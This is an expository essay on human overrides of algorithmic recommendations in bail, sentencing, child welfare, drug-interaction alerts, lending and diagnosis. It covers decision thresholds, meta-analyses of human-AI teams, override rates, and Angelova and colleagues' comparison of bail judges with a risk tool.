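Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. Let *Cw* be the gain from overriding a wrong recommendation and *Cr* the loss from overriding a right one. Overriding brings an expected gain of *p* × *Cw* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *Cr*. The expected gain is larger when *p* exceeds *Cr* ÷ (*Cr* + *Cw*). This threshold is 50% when *Cr* and *Cw* are equal, but it can be far lower or higher when they differ.

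Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain how to find the relative harm of each kind of error by asking a doctor about prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer is using a threshold of 10%, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

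If a tool recommends against a biopsy for one of this doctor's patients, *Cr* is 1 and *Cw* is 9, so the doctor should override once the chance of a dangerous cancer exceeds 10%. If the doctor puts that chance at 15%, the tool is probably right about this man, but the doctor should still override it. Among 100 such patients, overriding would find 15 cancers, worth 135 units, and lead to 85 unneeded biopsies, which subtract 85 units. A manager who counted only correct predictions would record 85 bad overrides. When the tool recommends a biopsy, the values of *Cr* and *Cw* swap, so the doctor should cancel it only if at least 90% sure that it is unnecessary.

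The rule doesn't justify an override just because cancer is serious. The hospital may already have set the tool's cutoff at 10% for that reason, and a doctor who then lowers it further counts the seriousness of cancer twice. In that case, the doctor needs a reason to think this patient's risk is higher than the tool's estimate.

### The broken leg

The best-known example of good grounds for an override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A statistical table gives a 90% chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the movies on any given Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays home. Broken legs are too rare for the table to include, but this one outweighs every factor it does include. Similarly, a bail judge might learn that a defendant with a perfect attendance record has bought a one-way ticket abroad.

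Meehl accepted that experts can notice facts a tool misses, such as a broken leg, but insisted on checking their guesses over many cases. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that judging predictions by their average accuracy nearly guarantees that the statistical rule will win. If 80 out of 100 defendants with identical files return to court, predicting "return" for all of them is right 80 times, and no other rule that uses only the file can beat that. A judge who makes exceptions without further information will do worse on average. The argument does not apply to a broken leg, because the judge knows about it and it isn't in the file.

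The standard reply, which Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave in 1989, is that experts see broken legs too often. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a decisive fact that makes the tool's recommendation wrong. The reviewer spots all ten but also imagines such a fact in 40 ordinary cases, where the tool is right 90% of the time. Overriding the tool corrects the ten real exceptions, but in the other 40 cases it spoils 36 right decisions and fixes 4 wrong ones by luck, for a net increase of 22 errors. The overrides would reduce errors only if the reviewer imagined no more than 12 broken legs while catching the ten real ones.

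Recht reports that in Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, the formula was more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46%, and the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%. Experts should have won more often if "broken legs", decisive facts that the formula leaves out, were common and experts were good at recognising them. However, Meehl's terms for the comparison gave both sides the same information. Studies that followed those terms show that people combine recorded facts poorly, but they are much weaker evidence about a judge who has information the tool lacks, such as a plane ticket.

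### Shared evidence and confident mistakes

Reviewers often have little information of their own. If a clerk records a missed court date under the wrong man's name, the error raises that man's risk score and also misleads the judge who reads his file. Because they share data, the reviewer tends to be wrong in the same cases as the tool. In the table, the tool is always 90% accurate and the reviewer 80%, and only the share of cases that both get wrong changes. The last column shows how accurate the reviewer would be if they chose the right side in every disagreement.

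| Both wrong (of 100 cases) | Disagreements | Tool right when they disagree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 98% |
| 6 | 18 | 78% | 94% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the reviewer's own judgment is wrong in every case where the tool is wrong, so overriding the tool based on that judgment can only make the result worse. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence, and two equally skilled people can differ greatly in how useful their overrides are.

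The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made systematically different errors. Overriding a tool is harder than pooling many answers, since a lone reviewer has to decide which answer to discard.

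Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases where human judgment helps. They compared radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Neither the radiologists nor the models were reliably better overall. But all eight models gave a positive result for the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, and the radiologists recognised some of these as false alarms. Alur and colleagues conclude that for these patients the radiologists outperformed every model.

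That conclusion depends on the measure, a form of correlation that gives a score of zero to anyone who answers "yes" for every patient. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without one, but also cleared 17 who had one. Letting the first or third radiologist overrule the models would have produced one more correct diagnosis in 148, while letting the second do so would have produced nine fewer. The reference answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share blind spots with these three.

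So the radiologists had information that the models lacked, but a simple veto would have wasted most of it. Alur and colleagues instead treat the expert's opinion as additional evidence, weighted according to how informative it has been among cases the models cannot distinguish. In another of their tests, people guessed from photographs whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the algorithm, but people's guesses still contained information missing from the algorithm's predictions.

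Letting reviewers override a tool only when they feel sure offers no general guarantee of a better result, even if both the reviewer and the tool are calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it always follows the same party. The only exception is that the rule can follow the other party when that party is completely certain.

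A reviewer's confidence may be justified across all cases but not in those where an accurate tool disagrees. Suppose a calibrated reviewer is 95% sure in each of 100 cases, and so is wrong in five. If the tool disagrees in exactly those five, the reviewer will override it five times and be wrong each time.

The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that combining judgments usually fails. In practice, it means an institution needs either a record of who was right in past disagreements or a rule that lets reviewers override the tool only for obvious errors. A strong impression of a defendant's character does not count as an obvious error the way a genuine broken-leg case does.

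### What experiments on human-AI combinations found

The historical benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in over 95% of the combinations a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

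The average conceals a split that matters a great deal for overrides. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
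|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The example fits this explanation. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so overrides needed the same ratio of caught errors to false overrides to improve the result, and only the people classifying birds exceeded it.

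These results come mostly from choices among fixed options, and they varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that repeated the discouraging pattern with a more capable model. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone.

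In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the earlier analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and pool 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). This loss is larger than the earlier one, but the systems and tasks were different, so the increase does not establish a trend. The new analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little direct evidence about bail or credit scores. Combinations that divided the work between person and AI did better, but those studies may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as something to test in future experiments.

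Both analyses make it unreasonable to expect a person who can accept or reject a more accurate tool's advice to improve on the tool's accuracy. They are weaker evidence against letting reviewers override a tool when they have information it lacks, because in a task like judging a hotel review from its text, a person is unlikely to have such information.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A software fault can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices, whereas a reviewer's mistakes tend to be scattered. Allegheny County's screening tool and the credit bureau Equifax have both had scoring faults. According to *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a notice from the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, Equifax sold inaccurate credit scores after introducing "test code" into a live scoring server. Equifax (2022) says that the problem lasted from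 March 17 to April 6, 2022, that fewer than 300,000 consumers had their scores shift by 25 points or more, and that only a small number of consumers may have received a different credit decision.

During a serious fault, the reviewer can become more likely than the tool to be right when they disagree. If the tool's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% while the reviewer's stays at 80%, and their errors are independent, disagreements rise from 26 to 44 in every 100 cases, and the tool is right in only 27% of those disagreements. The rise in disagreements is a warning of the fault, provided that reviewers are still forming their own opinions.

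People who handle one case at a time may not notice a smaller fault. Senator Warren's office cited a large bank's report that 18% of applicants had received wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points. A loan officer has no reason to question a score that is 8 points too low, but an analyst comparing this week's scores with last month's is much more likely to notice the fault.

A tool may also be used on people unlike those its developers tested it on, as when a hospital begins using an adult early-warning score on a children's ward. The measured accuracy no longer applies, and a nurse may realise this before the data show it. But human review does not necessarily improve the results in such cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Han Liu and colleagues, who tested people working with an AI system on examples unlike its training data. On three difficult tasks, people and the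 AI together did no better than the AI alone.

Finally, an override may reflect a patient's preferences rather than a disagreement about the facts. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate example, one patient has school-age children and badly wants to find any lethal cancer early, while another dislikes invasive procedures. Suppose the tool correctly estimates both men's risk at 8% but recommends a biopsy only above 10%. The doctor may still order a biopsy for the first man, and a more accurate score would not change that decision.

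## How often reviewers override, and what the rate shows

An institution can often calculate its override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, from records it already keeps. The catch rate is harder to calculate because it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

Published override rates range from 4% to 98%. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared 251,917 bail decisions from 2021 to 2023 with the advice of the city's tool, which estimates whether a defendant will return to court. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia. The child welfare figure comes from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), and the range for drug alerts covers 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United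 States.

| Setting | Recommendation | Override rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, New York City | Release on a promise to return | 70%, 49%, 17% | Violent felony, nonviolent felony and misdemeanor cases with this recommendation |
| Bail, New York City | Do not release on a promise alone | 4%, 11%, 25% | Violent felony, nonviolent felony and misdemeanor cases with this recommendation |
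| Bail, Kentucky | Release without secured money bail | 63% (median judge) | The judge's low- and moderate-risk defendants |
| Sentencing, Virginia | A lighter alternative to the usual jail or prison term | About 60% (median judge) | Nonviolent offenders with this recommendation |
| Child welfare, Allegheny County | Investigate | 39% | Reports flagged for investigation by default, December 2016 to November 2018 |
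| Drug-interaction alerts | Reconsider the prescription | 55% to 98% | Alerts shown to prescribers |
| Lending | Approve or decline | Rarely published | Applicants who pass the score, or applicants who fail it |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Doctors' higher override rates don't show that they resist their software more than call screeners resist theirs, because the denominators differ too much. Drug software issues an alert only when it finds a possible problem. One outpatient system issued 1,409 alerts on 52,654 prescriptions, and doctors overrode 545 of them, which is 39% of the alerts but 1% of the prescriptions. A bail tool, by contrast, scores nearly every defendant, including many whom any judge would release.

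Allegheny County's 39% covers only reports that the tool flagged. It leaves out unflagged reports, which staff could also choose to investigate. It also leaves out allegations that state law required the county to investigate whatever the score. These made up about a fifth of all allegations in 2017.

The rates also depend on what counts as an override. When the New York tool recommended release on a promise to return in violent felony cases, judges followed it 30% of the time. They set bail or ordered detention in 41% of cases and chose supervised release in most of the remaining 29%. Counting only bail and detention as overrides gives a rate of 41% instead of 70%. The tool also has a middle category, "consider all options", which no decision can contradict.

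Virginia's official figures look quite different from the figure in the table. About 80% of the state's felony sentences comply with its sentencing guidelines. But a recommendation for a lighter alternative adds to the sentences that count as compliant without replacing any, so a judge who rejects it and imposes the usual jail term still complies.

Even in bail decisions, override rates vary widely from place to place. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode 18% of recommendations, about a quarter of the rate at which New York judges overrode recommendations for release in violent felony cases.

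Lenders classify overrides by direction. A high-side override rejects an applicant whose score passes the cutoff, and a low-side override approves one whose score fails it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants pass and 300 fail, and loan officers reject 35 of those who passed and approve 30 of those who failed. The high-side rate is 5%, the low-side rate is 10% and the combined rate is 6.5%. If the lender instead reports low-side overrides as a share of all approved loans, the low-side rate is 4.3% (30 of 695).

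US bank supervisors expect lenders to record the reasons for overrides and to track low-side overrides (approving applicants who score below the cutoff) separately from high-side overrides (rejecting applicants who score above it). They also expect lenders to check how the low-side loans perform. Lenders can't check high-side overrides this way because rejected applicants have no loan to repay, a problem known as selective labels. Fair-lending examiners also look at whether officers make exceptions more readily for some groups of applicants than for others. Lenders seldom publish their low-side or high-side override rates.

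### Differences between judges

Reviewers also differ widely around the average. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict who followed the tool, but half of the variation was unexplained by anything the researchers observed about the judges.

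The judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If both groups handled similar defendants, the stricter judges' extra overrides did not measurably improve safety.

In nonviolent felony cases in New York, judges in the Bronx were more lenient than those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island, whatever the tool recommended. They followed 72% of recommendations for release, compared with 39% to 43% in the other boroughs, but also rejected a third of recommendations against release, compared with 3% to 9%. Their higher rate of following release recommendations therefore doesn't by itself show that they trusted the tool more.

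The type of charge also made a large difference. Judges followed 48% of release recommendations for people charged with violent assault and 11% for people charged with violent felonies involving firearms. New York law doesn't let judges set bail on the grounds that a defendant is dangerous, but it requires them to consider any history of using or possessing firearms. An earlier analysis from Goh and colleagues' research center found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court. We can't tell from the override rate whether the judges were trying to prevent violence or wrongly believed that these defendants wouldn't return to court.

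Some overrides seem to count the same fact twice. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the defendant had past warrants, past convictions or no current address, all of which the score already includes. The tool also requires a better score before it recommends release on a violent felony charge, even though people released on such charges are more likely than others to return to court.

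Overrides affect some groups more than others. Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black defendants and 77% of white defendants. Judges followed that advice for 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white defendants. The gap of 17 percentage points shrinks to nine after Goh and colleagues account for criminal history, housing and other factors.

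Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had looked at the tool's advice. A decision that differs from the recommendation may come from a judge who never read it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool.

Judges can also agree with a tool by coincidence. New York judges released 78% of all misdemeanor defendants on a promise to return to court. If they had chosen those defendants at random, they would have matched about 78% of the tool's release recommendations. They actually matched 83%. In Dane County, judges who never saw the recommendation agreed with it in about 70% of cases.

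### Fading influence in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk tool mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. For defendants rated low or moderate risk, the default became immediate release without secured money bail, but judges kept the final decision. If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac report that it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years.

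Many people whom judges refused to release without money bail presumably paid it and went home, so the median judge's override rate of 63% doesn't mean that most of these defendants stayed in jail. The override still made their freedom depend on having the money.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool statewide in 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent drug, larceny or fraud offenses. The state set the cutoff to recommend diversion for the 25% with the lowest risk. Diversion meant probation, another alternative to custody or, for those facing prison, a shorter jail term. Individual judges diverted between about 20% and almost 70% of the people recommended for it. The diversion rate among everyone eligible for the assessment barely changed, from 34% to 33%.

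Even so, the tool influenced sentences. An earlier version of the main Virginia study, by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, so their risks were similar but their recommendations differed. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The statewide incarceration rate didn't change, because heavier sentences for high-risk offenders offset lighter ones for low-risk offenders. A tool can therefore change who goes to jail even when judges reject most of its recommendations.

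That influence also seemed to decline over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges did not find the tool useful. If judges had instead learned from the tool and no longer needed to consult it, their decisions should have stayed close to its recommendations.

Judges also had aims that the score left out. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

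Judges may have refused to divert some people because the county had no alternative, such as a treatment program, to send them to. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because diversion rates were also low in many of Virginia's most populous counties.

### Overrides before the judge sees the case

Someone other than the judge sometimes rejects the tool's recommendation. In Virginia, prosecutors can see the sentencing score during plea negotiations and may agree with the defense on a specific sentence, which the judge then approves. In bail cases, a pretrial officer often calculates the score, interviews the defendant and writes a report for the court. Some officers can replace the tool's recommendation with their own.

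Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 cases in a large southeastern U.S. county that used the PSA. The county's matrix did not include a recommendation to detain, yet pretrial officers recommended detention in 78% of cases. Even among people with the lowest score for new violent crime, they recommended detaining 45%.

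| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Officer recommended release | 1,515 | 352 |
| Officer recommended detention | 3,635 | 2,984 |

The judges agreed with the officers in 53% of cases. The other 47% is not an override rate for the tool, because in 91% of these disagreements the judge released someone whom the officer wanted to detain, moving the decision back towards the matrix. The judges agreed with the matrix on whether to release or detain in 61% of cases. The matrix also recommends conditions of release, such as supervision, but these counts do not show whether the judges followed them.

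Official override rates can also understate how often officers disagree with a tool. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Officers there can override a recommendation from the state's bail tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, if they give a written reason. Under state guidelines, they should not override more than 15% of recommendations. An officer can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and writing a note that urges the court to do something else.

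Officers can also override the tool without recording a disagreement, by changing the information they enter. The score depends partly on whether the defendant has a job and a history of drug abuse, and officers interpret both loosely. One officer told Riley about changing these entries when a defendant was close to the cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new version. The court then receives what looks like the tool's own recommendation, and the officer is officially counted as having agreed with it.

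Some officers override the tool to protect themselves. One refused to recommend bond for people charged with rape, in case a released defendant attacked someone else, and explained, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." Leaving the decision to the judge is a safeguard only if the judge examines the case independently. A judge who assumes the officer has already weighed the evidence may defer to a recommendation made out of fear of blame.

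### Drug alerts and fatigue

Drug-interaction software warns prescribers when two drugs may be harmful together. The meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found that prescribers override most of these alerts. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unhelpful warnings stop paying attention to them. However, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found that researchers had no consistent way to measure alert fatigue.

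A high override rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. If 90% of drug alerts are irrelevant, a fully attentive doctor should override 90% of them. The systematic review *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for research up to the end of 2024, describes the alerts' relevance and accuracy as variable and their effect on patients as unproven. Drug alerts therefore provide little evidence about how doctors treat a tool that is usually right. Hospitals commonly try to make the alerts more relevant by showing only the more serious ones or by taking a patient's laboratory results into account.

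Asking experts to judge each override is more informative than the override rate alone. In the outpatient system where doctors overrode 39% of alerts, a low rate for drug alerts, reviewers compared the orders with standard medical references and judged only about 12 of 545 overrides (2%) appropriate. Some of those overrides may have been better than the reviewers judged, because a reference work can't account for everything a doctor knows about a patient. Reviewers of other systems have judged a much larger share of overrides appropriate.

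### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Two reviewers can have the same override rate but very different catch rates and false-override rates. Suppose each handles 1,000 recommendations from a tool that is right in 900 cases, and each overrides 100.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | 20 | 90 |
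| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Right final decisions (of 1,000) | 960 | 820 |

Reviewer A raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, while Reviewer B lowers it to 82%, no better than overriding 100 cases at random. Both override 10% of cases, so a manager who considers that a healthy rate would approve of both.

If an institution knows how often its tool is wrong, it can use the override rate to calculate the maximum number of errors reviewers caught and the minimum number of correct recommendations they rejected. Reviewers who override 2% of recommendations from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time have caught at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override was correct. If they override far more often than the tool is wrong, many of their overrides must have rejected good advice.

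In New York, among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release and who got out before trial, 92% attended every court date. If everyone with that recommendation would have attended at the same rate, eight in 100 of the recommendations would have been wrong by this measure. Judges rejected 70 in 100, so at least 62 of those 70 overrides would have been unnecessary for getting the person back to court. The true number could be lower, because judges may have detained the people most likely to abscond, and supervision may have helped some of those released to attend.

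### Records that would explain the rate

An institution can separate deference from real agreement by recording the reviewer's provisional decision before showing the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. The software should also log whether the reviewer opened the recommendation, because judges like those in Pennsylvania may never look at it.

The record also has to preserve the original inputs, score and recommendation, and every later change with the name of the person who made it. Otherwise, a court can't tell whether an officer accepted the tool's advice or changed the inputs until the advice was acceptable. Each person's decision needs its own entry, so that a judge who rejects an officer's recommendation doesn't appear to have rejected the tool's.

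A reviewer's reason for an override is most useful when it shows whether the file contained a factual error, the tool lacked information, the reviewer had a different aim, or no suitable alternative was available. "Professional judgment" could mean any of the four. Reviewers may also give whichever reason is easiest to defend, so the institution should compare their reasons with the pattern of their decisions. If judges say they are responding to individual circumstances but reject nearly every release recommendation in firearm cases, they are probably basing those decisions on the charge.

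Fatigue should show up as a change over time. A hospital can track how many alerts each doctor receives and how often the doctor responds appropriately. A lasting drop in appropriate responses, especially after an increase in alerts, would suggest fatigue. If the doctor has overridden the same kind of alert since the first day, the alert itself may be unhelpful.

None of this shows whether the overrides were right. In the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and colleagues proposed measures that separate justifiable overrides from failures to follow good alerts, according to HealthExec. Someone has to review individual cases to tell the two apart, ideally without knowing what the original reviewer decided. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because a hospital that examines only overrides will miss the wrong advice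 its doctors followed.

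## Whether overrides fall on the right cases

A hospital can check overrides by asking specialists to re-examine the alerts its doctors rejected, but a court can't check bail decisions this way. Rereading a jailed defendant's file does not show whether that person would have returned for trial (the selective labels problem). Researchers therefore compare reviewers' decisions with the tool's across many cases. If reviewers mainly override the tool's mistakes, outcomes should be better than they would have been under the tool alone.

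### Bail judges at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in a 2023 working paper, which covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

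Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. Because the tool recommended release far more often than detention, overrides towards detention slightly outnumbered overrides towards release.

The judges had little chance to form an impression of the defendants. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report listed the tool's inputs along with facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone number, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The researchers had copies of these reports, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

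A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people than its cutoff allows, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about risk tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

1. Measure the share of defendants the judge released, and the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again (the misconduct rate).
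2. Find the score cutoff that would release the same share of defendants.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that cutoff had gone free, including people whom judges actually jailed.
4. Subtract the tool's estimated rate from the judge's rate. A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the tool.

The third step is to estimate outcomes that nobody saw. The court assigned judges more or less at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so low-scoring defendants should be similar from one judge to the next. Some judges released nearly all of these defendants and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%. The line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, who made up about 84.5% of the total.

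Suppose a judge releases 845 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them (16%) miss court or are arrested again. If she had instead released the 845 defendants the tool rated safest, about 117 would have done so. Her overrides led to about 18 more failures for the same number of releases, so they fell on the wrong cases more often than on the right ones.

On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than under the tool at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split and also conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

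The comparison with chance follows from two averages. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. The judges must therefore have jailed people who were, on average, safer than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have increased the number of incidents, from about 13 to nearly 15 for every 100 people arrested, because judges released only 83% of defendants.

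The 90% figure is also more certain than the 69%. Its standard error is about six percentage points, and a more cautious version of the method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still placed at least 87% of judges below the tool. The 69% figure, from the comparison with chance, has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

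### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so a court that monitored override rates would not have identified them. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested several characteristics and this was the only one that stood out, so it could be a coincidence.

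To find out why one group of judges outperformed the other, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The predictions reflect the judges' usual habits and leave out anything else that influenced a particular case. The predicted decisions for the two groups performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were worse. So the groups differed mainly in how they used information the tool didn't have.

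The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officer's warnings, which were more informative. They also set money bail about ten percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, although the report did not include what a defendant could afford. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

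A shocking case could also distort the weaker judges' decisions. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. It was therefore not what Meehl called a "broken leg", a fact about the person being judged that justifies overriding the prediction. Yet over the following four shifts the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably fall.

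Some of the better judges' success may have come from the conditions they set after deciding to release someone. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision helped people return to court, these judges would have had lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at choosing whom to release. The study's evidence about how the judges reasoned is suggestive, as its authors acknowledge, and it can't fully separate the effect of better predictions from the effect of these conditions.

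### One permitted goal and uncertain scores

The method assumes that every judge is pursuing the same goal. That is reasonable in this city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. With those weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

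They also checked whether judges who seemed weak were trading accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer, the opposite of what a trade-off would produce.

These checks can't detect every private aim a judge might have, such as releasing a risky defendant so that he can care for a sick parent. That release is still a mistake by the legal standard, but training in prediction would not change the judge's decision. The method is even less suited to sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several goals.

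The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to rank the judges reliably. The judges averaged about 610 cases each. If a judge released 500 people with a true misconduct rate of 15%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the tool. The researchers therefore estimated what share of judges did worse than the tool after allowing for chance, instead of counting the judges whose raw results were worse.

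Even the "high-skill" label in their comparisons is loose. It covers every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would qualify. The group as a whole outperformed the tool by 1.5 percentage points, but it may include several judges who did not.

However, luck explains only part of the differences between judges. When the researchers split the cases into an earlier and a later half, judges' results in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they corrected for noise. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every reviewer. Following the tool strictly would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best. But a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would need far more cases per judge to identify them.

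### Lenders with more discretion

Lenders can test overrides more directly, because they can give some people more freedom to override than others and then compare repayment. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran such an experiment with 428 firms that supply goods on credit. The firms subscribed to a service that uses a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. A random half received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendations.

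The firms without a slider could still lend more or less than the service recommended, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The gap between the recommended limits and actual lending grew by 18% more among firms with the slider. Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more, which suggests that the extra adjustments contained useful information.

The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. The lenders probably knew most about the firms on which the model had the least data. The lenders' advantage could shrink as more information about small firms goes online.

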